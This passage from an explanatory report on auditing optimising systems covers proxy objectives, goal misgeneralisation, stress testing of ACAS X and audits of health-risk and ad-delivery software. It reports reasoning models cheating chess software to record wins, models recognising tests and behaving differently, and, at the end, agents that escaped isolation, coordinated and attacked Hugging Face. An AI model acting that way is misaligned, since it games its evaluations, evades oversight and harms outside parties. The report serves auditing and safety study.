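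The other four proxies caused no such decline. In an aeroplane game, for example, the proxy rewarded staying alive with little shooting, and the true reward was the score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which increased both rewards. A flawed proxy can therefore be optimised a good deal without lowering the true reward, so the auditor has to test each proxy.

The proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most of Pan and colleagues' cases, including some that failed. Tests on small systems would have missed the abrupt failures. Auditors should therefore repeat their measurements whenever engineers make a component more capable, and examine its behaviour as well as its average score. Pan and colleagues also suggest comparing each new policy with a trusted one and flagging unusual behaviour.

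### Whether anyone can predict the breaking point

Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the point where optimisation turns harmful in advance. They rely partly on a model by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), which treats a proxy *M* as the goal *G* plus a discrepancy ξ:

*M* = *G* + ξ

The result depends on how common extreme values of the discrepancy ξ are. If ξ is normally distributed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If ξ and *G* both follow power laws and extreme values are more common in ξ, then among the options with the highest proxy scores, a higher score goes with a worse outcome. In that case, an optimiser that searches widely enough mostly finds options that the proxy greatly overrates.

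Maier, Maier and David point out that developers can't write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so they can't know how the discrepancy between that goal and the proxy is distributed. They consider the harmful case a plausible default and conclude that developers need to limit optimisation. They acknowledge that the underlying results cover only particular families of distributions.

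Despite this uncertainty, an auditor can often measure an outcome that nobody can write down as a formula. The household can say when it is cold, for example. Gao and colleagues also predicted gold scores well beyond the range of their original data, using gold scores from lower optimisation pressures. They warn that their formulas may fail for systems that can manipulate the proxy on purpose. The abrupt failures that Pan and colleagues found are another reason to be cautious about extrapolating from a smooth curve.

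Neth discusses a more modest strategy of optimising until the true outcome starts to get worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. People need to know only whether the outcome is improving, not by how much. This would work well for the heating controller, where a mistake means one cold evening. It would not work if the damage were irreversible or slow to appear, or if the system resisted being switched off. In those cases optimisation has to stop before the outcome starts to get worse, and the argument for a wide safety margin is much stronger.

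### Reward hacking in language models

Language models can find gaps between the proxy and the intended outcome on their own. Maier, Maier and David cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to win against a strong chess program. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the software to register a win once they had inferred that they could not beat the program legally.

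This behaviour makes it harder to measure what models can do. If a test of chess ability counts such wins as successes, it measures how well the model can get the software to record a win. Counting them as failures comes closer to measuring whether the model can play chess, but the model's score will still be too high if some of the cheating goes unnoticed.

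## Testing behaviour under changed conditions

If two objectives have always favoured the same choices, an auditor cannot tell from logs which one a component pursues. To find out, the auditor looks for quantities that moved together in training or past operation, creates conditions that separate them, and observes which one the component follows.

### A test table for the heating controller

Suppose a trained network has replaced the hand-written heating controller. It receives the electricity price and readings from the wall sensor and another thermometer in the middle of the room. In training, the price was always €0.30 and the two readings always agreed. The network learned to heat the room to 19.5 °C, but nobody knows whether it is saving money or energy, or which reading it relies on.

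Before running any test, the auditor writes down what each candidate objective predicts. The price stays at €0.30 in the lamp and ice-pack tests.

| Moved together in training | Change that separates them | Prediction | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill and energy use | Price falls to €0.10, both readings 19 °C | Follows the bill: 1.5 kWh | Follows energy use: 0.5 kWh |
| Sensor and room | Lamp by the sensor: sensor 19 °C, room 18 °C | Follows the sensor: 0.5 kWh | Follows the room: 1.5 kWh |
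| Sensor and room | Ice pack on the sensor: sensor 18 °C, room 19 °C | Follows the sensor: 1.5 kWh | Follows the room: 0.5 kWh |

The auditor needs to run both the lamp test and the ice pack test. A network that uses whichever reading is higher would buy 0.5 kWh in both, so the lamp test alone would suggest that it follows the sensor, and the ice pack test alone would suggest that it follows the room.

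Changing one thing at a time also helps. If the price fell to €0.10 while the lamp was on, the test could not distinguish a network that followed the bill and the sensor from one that followed energy use and the room, because both would buy 1.5 kWh.

The table can include only the conditions the auditor thought of. Most cold hours are dark, for example, so a network with a clock might have learned to heat at night, and only testing it on a mild night or a freezing afternoon would reveal this. An auditor who has the training data can calculate the correlation between each pair of inputs and start with the most strongly correlated pairs. Extreme values, such as the negative prices in the review of the written formula, belong in the table too.

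### Experiments that moved the goal

The best-known experiments of this kind used agents trained to play simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

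An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so a success rate means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and found that the trained agent missed the real one only a little less often. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and reported that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. An auditor who saw only the 59% might have concluded that the agent was usually after the coin. The trained agent's small advantage may just reflect practice at avoiding monsters and lava.

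When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and more variation helped further. Variation helped less in a similar experiment with cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. Developers who say they varied the training conditions should therefore expect the auditor to ask by how much.

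In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line. When it was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training reward makes this choice wrong, because the designers never specified whether colour or shape mattered. The auditor would have to ask the designers which one they intended.

A test can also change the relative numbers of objects an agent encounters. In a game called Keys and Chests, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

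A test that separates candidate objectives often leaves several explanations, and the auditor then needs another test. The CoinRun agent might have been heading right, or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. An auditor who had inferred the objective from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

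Shah and colleagues found that running a system for longer can be enough to distinguish between two goals. Their agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could collect shields for protection. They trained it for 25 steps at a time, and monsters were almost always present during those steps. When they ran it for 200 steps, it destroyed most of the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. Agents trained for 100 steps at a time did not have this problem.

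In that game, the agent itself created the new conditions by destroying the monsters. In another experiment, an agent learning to chop trees became good enough to cut down nearly all of them before it learned to leave some standing. An auditor should therefore consider how the component will have changed its surroundings after it has been successful for a while.

### Telling a lost skill from a different goal

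A component may also fail in new conditions because it can no longer do the task. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with an expert bot to follow. When they turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it received its past rewards as input.

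Only the second failure is goal misgeneralisation, and it led to a much lower score. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the agent that followed the wrong bot scored well below zero.

When a component performs badly, an auditor can help determine whether it has the wrong goal or lacks ability by testing it in unfamiliar conditions where the rival goals call for the same behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks that agents with low scores on "distinguishing" levels, where the goals call for different behaviour, still do well on the other levels. It also scores them on the suspected proxy goal, which the researchers never used in training. In its version of Keys and Chests, the agent could reach at most three chests in a distinguishing level, so carrying more than three keys suggested that it valued keys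 too much.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that the component be able to achieve the intended goal in the new conditions. They provisionally count it as capable if a little extra training or a different prompt gets it to do the task well. An auditor can run the same test, but success doesn't prove that the component already had the skill, since the extra training may have taught it.

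Langosco and colleagues also give a statistical test. They calculate *p*_goal, the average probability of the observed path over all the goals an agent might have, and *p*_rule, its average probability over arbitrary fixed policies. If the two explanations start out equally plausible, then

*P*(goal-directed | path) = *p*_goal / (*p*_goal + *p*_rule)

In a small grid, a policy that went to the goal's old position scored 0.9999 for goal-directedness, as high as one that went to the correct position. A policy that got stuck when its starting point changed scored 0.07. Langosco and colleagues concede that the score quickly becomes impractical to calculate in larger environments.

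Suppose that in the heating tests the network buys 0.5 kWh when the price falls to €0.10. It may be saving energy, or the unusual price may have disrupted it and the amount may be a coincidence. To find out which, the auditor can keep the price at €0.10 and start the room at several other temperatures. If the network heats the room to 19.5 °C every time, it can still control the temperature and is not responding to the price. If it buys erratic amounts, it has lost that ability, and the auditor learns little about its objective from the test.

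### Separating tests for language-model agents

A language model can pick up the wrong goal from a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6, each of which required asking the user for the values of two unknowns. Gopher could handle one unknown or three, but when asked for 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It had treated asking the user a question as part of the task.

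Arghal and colleagues ran a separating test on a more recent agent by leaving useless keys in its grid. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the training conditions are ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal under other conditions. The proof does not show how often this happens.

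*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, points out that in a long task, a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Some developers train models to score each step of an agent's reasoning. The survey notes that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that the method would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralisation. Clear demonstrations of it still seem easier to produce in games than in agents that do office work.

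The same design is easy to apply to a purchasing agent. Suppose the agent learned from shopping sites that always listed the cheapest suitable product first. The auditor moves that product to third place and sees what the agent buys. To check whether the agent can compare prices, the auditor also asks it which product is cheapest. If it answers correctly but buys the product at the top, it can compare prices and its mistake has another cause.

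### Searching for violations of a requirement

All these tests begin with a suspicion about the objective. Engineers can also begin with a requirement and have a computer search for conditions that violate it, a method called *falsification*. They usually write the requirement in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how measurements change over time.

Each requirement has a *robustness* score, which is positive when the system meets the requirement with room to spare and negative when it violates it. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) gives the formal definitions. For "the room is always above 16 °C", where *T*(*t*) is the temperature at time *t*, the score is the smallest margin over the period:

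ρ = min over *t* of [*T*(*t*) − 16]

For "the room is never at or below 16 °C for two hours running", the score takes the warmest moment in each two-hour window and then the worst of those windows:

ρ = min over *t* of max over *t*′ from *t* to *t* + 2 of [*T*(*t*′) − 16]

Suppose five hourly readings are 17, 15, 15.5, 16.5 and 17 °C. The stricter requirement scores −1, while the looser one scores +0.5 because even the worst window reaches 16.5 °C.

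The search then looks for the starting state and inputs that minimise the score. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that the nested minimums and maximums make the score an irregular function of the inputs. Engineers therefore tend to use search methods that need only the score and not its slope.

In cold weather, the hand-written heating controller lets the room cool to 21 − 5*p* degrees before it buys any heat, where *p* is the price in euros. For the stricter requirement, this gives a robustness of 5 − 5*p*. If the auditor allows prices up to €3.00, the search finds a violation at €3.00, where the room cools to 6 °C and the robustness is −10. If the auditor allows prices only up to €0.90, the lowest robustness is 0.5 and the search finds no violation. The result depends on which inputs the auditor considers possible. In a system too complicated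 for a formula, a search may also miss violations.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

The worst failure may be too improbable to need action, so Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely failure. They point out that some failures are always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into any driver's lane at the last moment.

Their method requires a simulator and a probability for each *disturbance x*, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. It searches for the sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure and has the highest total probability:

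maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*_n | *s*_n), provided the run ends in failure

Here *s* is the state of the simulation at each step. A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the disturbances. At every step it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward, and adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. At the end of the run it receives a bonus if the system failed, or otherwise a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, which measures how far the run was from a failure. The penalty guides the search before it has found any failures. The bonus must be large enough that the algorithm doesn't score better with ordinary, harmless runs.

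If high electricity prices become less likely as they rise, adaptive stress testing would return a price just above €1.00, where the room first becomes too cold. But if most high prices come from misplaced decimal points, it might well return €3.00. The result depends on the auditor's estimate of which prices are likely, as much as the result of falsification depends on the list of allowed prices.

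The algorithm controls only the random numbers that drive the simulator, and it can replay the same numbers to return to an earlier point. It works without access to the system's internals, so Lee and colleagues could test a collision-avoidance program that they had only as compiled software.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The program was a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to replace an older system, TCAS. Both warn pilots of an impending collision and tell them how to avoid it, for example by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS follows a large set of hand-written rules, while ACAS X uses a table of costs. Even a small change to one of the TCAS rules can have effects that are hard to predict.

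In the version for airliners, each situation in the table combines the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advice, and the time until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. Reaching a collision has a large cost. Issuing advice, strengthening it and reversing it have smaller costs. A computer calculates the table in advance, starting from the moment of possible collision and working backwards:

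*C*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ_*s′* *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min over *a′* of *C*(*s′*, *a′*)

The cost *C* of giving advice *a* in situation *s* is the immediate cost *c* plus the average cost of whatever follows, assuming the system gives the best advice from then on. The probabilities *P* allow for slow pilots and random manoeuvres by the other aircraft. In flight, the exact situation is always uncertain, so the system averages the costs over the possible situations and picks the advice with the lowest average.

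Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for an alert (the real figures are different). If an alert would reduce the probability of a collision from 3% to 1%, the expected penalty is 20 with an alert (10 for the alert and 10 for the remaining risk) and 30 without one, so the system alerts. If an alert would reduce the probability from 0.5% to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 11 with an alert and 5 without one, so the system stays silent.

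Some of the resulting behaviour looks like a fault. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the system issues no advice in the last moments before a collision, because neither climbing nor descending would avoid it and an alert would only add to the cost. It also delays its advice when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, until it is clearer which will be higher. An auditor who saw this silence in a log would have to check the costs to tell whether it was intentional.

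### What the tests of ACAS X found

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case within a set of assumptions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes earlier work that proved models of ACAS X safe if, among other things, pilots react within an assumed time. The proofs depend on defining the region in which a piece of advice is safe. One definition describes the aircraft's future positions directly, so it is easy to understand but slow to check. Another divides the region into cases that a real controller could check quickly. An auditor can compare the advice from the real cost table with such a region and investigate any that falls outside it.

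This kind of proof does not apply to a pilot who reacts more slowly than assumed. Lee and colleagues add that exhaustive methods struggle with large systems, so researchers often verify a simplified model or only part of the system.

Stress testing covers fewer cases but runs the actual software. Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of them. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble, and the search steered them towards it, so 18% is not a failure rate for ACAS X. Ordinary random simulation found no near-collisions in the same computing time.

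In several near-collisions, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so an aircraft told to climb because it was above the other was below it when the climb began. Other near-collisions occurred only when aircraft turned very sharply or pilots did the opposite of what the system advised before complying.

With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found a near-collision, and some of these exposed a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. Aircraft exchange messages in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. In rare cases all three received conflicting messages, and the system told them all to follow the same climb rate, which kept them at similar altitudes as they converged. The developers already knew of the flaw and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

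Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters where only one system failed. Starting from 2,700 encounters, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. Some of the 28 occurred because ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which is also one way it avoids unnecessary alerts. Even so, ACAS X was safer overall in much larger sets of ordinary simulations, with 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions than TCAS and about half as many alerts.

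The test results went to the developers, who spent 15 months alternately evaluating and adjusting the system. The changes that Katz and colleagues describe came mostly from real flights. Two series of test flights, with 279 scripted encounters in all, led the team to update its simulation tools and revealed several performance problems. Nine months of flying across the United States then showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft needed adjustment. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

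### What a clean set of tests establishes

Suppose a component passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes the probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. That may not be good enough for a controller that makes a decision every hour, because a rate of 0.1% would mean about nine failures a year. The auditor would need three billion runs without a failure to get a bound of one in a billion. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.16%.

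The runs must be independent. An auditor who gives a language model 30 prompts 100 times each has 3,000 runs, but if the model tends to respond to a given prompt in the same way each time, the evidence is closer to that from 30 runs and the bound is closer to 10%. The runs also count for less if engineers have already used the same cases to fix the component.

The bound also applies only to the conditions from which the auditor drew the tests. The CoinRun agent could have passed any number of levels with the coin at the right-hand end without revealing what it did when the coin was elsewhere. Nor does the bound apply to results from falsification or adaptive stress testing, because those methods choose their cases deliberately.

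When failures are rare, an auditor can use *importance sampling*, which draws dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and gives them less weight in the result. If faulty sensors are 50 times as common in the tests as in real houses, each failure with a faulty sensor counts as a fiftieth of a failure. The estimate's accuracy depends on how accurately the auditor knows how common faulty sensors are in real houses.

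The component can also pass its tests while the wider system fails. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended, and they see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters.

### Errors in the simulator

Running more simulations reduces the uncertainty due to chance but doesn't correct mistakes in the simulator. Lee and colleagues simulated perfect sensors and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay, which probably hid some failures. They also left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so some of the reckless manoeuvres they found are even less likely than in the simulator. These two simulator errors don't cancel out, because they affect different encounters.

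The auditor can check the simulator by replaying recorded events and seeing whether it reproduces them. For the heating controller, the auditor could enter last winter's weather and energy use and compare the simulated temperatures with the real ones. The scripted ACAS X flights also helped check the simulation tools, but they included only encounters in which the aircraft could stay safely apart. Failures of a heating controller are safer to reproduce, so the auditor should repeat the most important ones on real equipment. If a simulated failure doesn't recur there, the fault may be in the simulator.

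### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently with a real user than in a situation that looks like a test. An auditor would find this condition difficult to vary, because nearly everything an auditor does looks like a test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Within each company's family, the newest model did best. The scores depend partly on the materials, since 11% of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed was due to which model had written them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of all six models studied.

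These results concern what models can recognise when asked. A model may still not notice a test unprompted, or may notice it and not act differently. Whether a model mentions the test is a poor guide to whether it noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute on two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, the newer version identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for the older one, but it spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. The paper also cites experiments in which changing models' internal awareness of being tested altered their safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

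An auditor can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks and comparing the results with records of ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend reporting each test's result together with how recognisable the test is. If the model behaves worse in ordinary use than in the tests, the 3/*n* bound from those tests no longer applies to the deployed system.

### After a failed test

The household still needs heating while engineers work on a faulty objective, and the quickest protection is a limit on the component's outputs. If the sensor sticks at 18 °C, the controller buys 1.5 kWh every hour, or 36 kWh a day. A daily cap of 12 kWh would stop it after eight hours. The cap would also stop it on a very cold day when the house needed more, so the auditor has to test the cap as well. ACAS X has a softer limit, which adds penalties during flight for advice to descend near the ground.

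A limit doesn't change the objective, so the optimiser will still do whatever scores best within that limit. If the tests reveal the wrong objective and not just an extreme output, a simpler *fallback controller* is safer. For the house, this could be an ordinary thermostat, which would waste some energy but has so few rules that the auditor can check them all. The thermostat needs its own sensor, because if it relied on one stuck at 18 °C, it would never switch the heating off.

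The auditor must also decide when the fallback takes over. It could reasonably do so when the two thermometers differ by more than 1 °C, the price is outside the tested range, or the room is within 1 °C of the 16 °C limit. Control should return to the optimiser only after someone has found the cause, or the system may keep switching between the optimiser and the fallback.

Passing results need to be revisited when conditions change. The designers of TCAS made assumptions about air traffic that were reasonable in the 1990s. As traffic grew denser, the system issued more and more unnecessary alerts. For the heating controller, the audit report could list these triggers:

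| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier introduces a new tariff | Tests that separate the bill from energy use |
| Someone moves or replaces a sensor | Lamp and ice-pack tests |
| The controller gains a new device, such as the fan heater | Lamp and ice-pack tests, and the search for violations |
| Engineers retrain or update the controller | All tests, on the old and new versions |
| The household changes | Interviews about the intended outcome |
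| Failures in use exceed the tested bound | The whole audit |

The last trigger works only if somebody counts failures. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they tell a pilot to manoeuvre, and researchers and regulators collect these reports to look for problems. Suppose the heating controller passed 3,000 tests, which puts its failure rate below about 0.1%, and then failed three times in its first 300 hours of use. At a rate of 0.1%, three or more independent failures in 300 hours would happen less than 0.4% of the time. The household should switch to the thermostat, and the auditor should look for a condition in the house that the tests left out.

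## What audits of systems in use have found

Most of the experiments described so far used simulators, test benches or models that researchers had trained for the purpose. Auditors have also examined optimisers already in use, including software that picks patients for extra care and a system that decides who sees an advertisement. Nobody had planted an objective in these systems for the auditors to find, and what the auditors could see depended on whether they were customers, users or people invited to examine the system.

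### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use software to rank patients by risk. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. At the hospital where they worked, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the software prompted a doctor to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

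The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs for the coming year. Cost was a defensible proxy because sicker patients usually cost more and one purpose of the programme was to save money.

The researchers got their data from the hospital, a customer of the manufacturer, and contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients and included the software's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted, and the patients' later costs and health. The software did not use race as an input.

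To measure health separately from cost, they counted each patient's active chronic conditions and checked blood pressure and laboratory results. They then asked whether Black and White patients with the same score *R* had the same average outcome *Y*:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

Black and White patients with the same score had roughly equal costs, but the Black patients were in worse health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. An auditor who tested the software only against its written objective would have found little wrong with it.

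This is because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, demands from work, discrimination and distrust of doctors. A more accurate prediction of cost would reproduce this difference, so better training on the same label could not have fixed the problem.

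Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

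| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first set of predictions to the last, although the three sets were highly correlated and a developer could have justified any of the labels. None of the predictors came close to the 46.5% in the simulation, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which can't be known in advance.

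The doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores. This difference could easily be chance (*P* = 0.83 in the study's own test), though Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

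After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The manufacturer planned to build on this test in a later version, so the 84% doesn't measure a change in patients' care.

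The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so the study may understate need among patients with poor access to care. The study also assumes, as the health systems did, that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without the extra help.

### Who sees an advertisement

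An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Facebook's delivery system chooses which members of that audience see the advertisement. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali and colleagues investigated the delivery system's choices without access to Facebook's code or data. They bought matched advertisements and compared the audiences that each one reached. Because the advertisements were matched, any difference between their audiences must come from delivery rather than from the advertiser's targeting.

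An advertisement's budget and content each contributed significantly to the skew, even when the targeting was highly inclusive. Ali and colleagues attribute this partly to Facebook's predictions of which users would find an advertisement relevant, and partly to the market for users' attention. For example, if women cost more to reach than men because more advertisers compete for them, a system that tries to reach as many people as possible on a small budget will reach mostly men, even though neither the advertiser nor Facebook asked for that.

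A skewed audience may be harmless or even useful for most products, but for housing and jobs it means that some people never hear of an opportunity. The US Department of Justice sued Meta, Facebook's owner, under the Fair Housing Act over skewed ad delivery, and the two sides settled in 2022.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the remedy, Meta's Variance Reduction System, which covers advertisements for housing, employment and credit. While an advertisement is running, the system compares the people who have seen it with those who were eligible to see it, at first by gender and race and later by age as well. If men are over-represented, the system changes the bidding to slow delivery to men, speed up delivery to women, or both. It does not explicitly use an individual's gender or race when it bids, but if it works, the effect is the same as if it did.

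The settlement gave Meta a new measurable target, the difference between the eligible and actual audiences. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, 2025) tested the remedy from outside the company with real advertisements. The system reduced the difference but raised advertisers' cost of reaching each person, so a given budget reached fewer people.

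An invented example shows how a system can meet its target without serving the target's purpose. Suppose half the eligible audience for a housing advertisement are women, and $100 reaches 600 men and 400 women. After the correction, the cost per person rises from 10 to 12.5 cents, so $100 reaches 400 men and 400 women. The audience now matches the gender split of the eligible population, but no additional women see the advertisement and 200 fewer men do. Imana found that the terms of the settlement allow an implementation that does not meaningfully improve people's access to opportunities.

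Imana also tested an alternative that avoided this. It met the settlement's goals, showed the advertisements to more people in every group, and cost advertisers less. An auditor assessing a remedy should therefore check both whether the proportions match and how many people in each group the remedy reaches for the same money.

Buying advertisements lets auditors show that delivery is skewed and that changing the budget or the content changes the skew, but it cannot show which of Facebook's predictions is responsible or what its engineers knew. It also measures only who saw an advertisement, not who got the flat or the job.

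### Feeds ranked by engagement and by stated preference

Social media companies often rank posts by *engagement*, meaning how likely the user is to click, reply or share. It is hard to tell from engagement data whether this gives users what they want, since people also reply to posts that annoy them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli and colleagues surveyed Twitter users to compare the platform's engagement-based timeline with a chronological one and with timelines built from users' stated preferences.

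Each user judged about twenty tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the user valued it, −1 if the user did not and 0 if the user was indifferent, and the ten highest-scoring tweets became that user's stated-preference timeline. In a second version, the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the score of any tweet that expressed hostility towards a political out-group.

The deduction is too small to override a preference. A hostile tweet that the user valued scores 0.5 and still ranks above any tweet the user was indifferent to. If a user valued six tweets and was indifferent to eight, both versions include all six and fill the last four places from the eight, but the second version chooses the less hostile tweets first. The two timelines therefore satisfy the user's stated preferences equally well.

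The second version had less angry, partisan and hostile content than the first version, the engagement-based timeline or the chronological one. By their own account, users were no worse off with less hostile content, which is good evidence that a ranking can reduce divisive content without overriding what people say they want.

The study is weaker evidence about how a platform would work if it adopted such a ranking. The researchers built the timelines from answers that users had already given, so they did not test how people would respond to using them for a month. A platform could not ask users about every post, so it would have to predict their answers, and those predictions would be a new proxy with its own gap from the intended objective. People who write posts would also adapt to whatever the new ranking rewarded. Testing these effects would take a field experiment that changes people's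 ordinary feeds and runs long enough for the effects to appear.

### What the Digital Services Act opens to auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to disclose some of what outsiders would otherwise have to infer. Their terms and conditions must state the main parameters their recommender systems use and why those parameters matter. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. An auditor can use that version as a comparison, much as Milli and colleagues used a chronological timeline.

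Regulators can require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data if they need it to study risks to society in the EU. These powers could help answer questions that Ali and colleagues could not answer by buying advertisements, such as which prediction produces a skew.

The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. The auditors judge whether the platform complies with the Act. A platform that ranks posts by predicted engagement can satisfy the disclosure rule by saying so accurately, even if engagement is a poor measure of what its users want. The auditors consider the choice of objective only indirectly, when they examine whether the platform has assessed and reduced the risks its recommender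 creates, as the Act requires. A favourable opinion is therefore not evidence that a platform's ranking serves its users.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

In July 2026 OpenAI tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a *flag*, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could do this themselves, but the agents' written objective was to get a pass from an automated scorer.

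About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another set up a shared message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, so investigators had to work out what goal the agents were pursuing.

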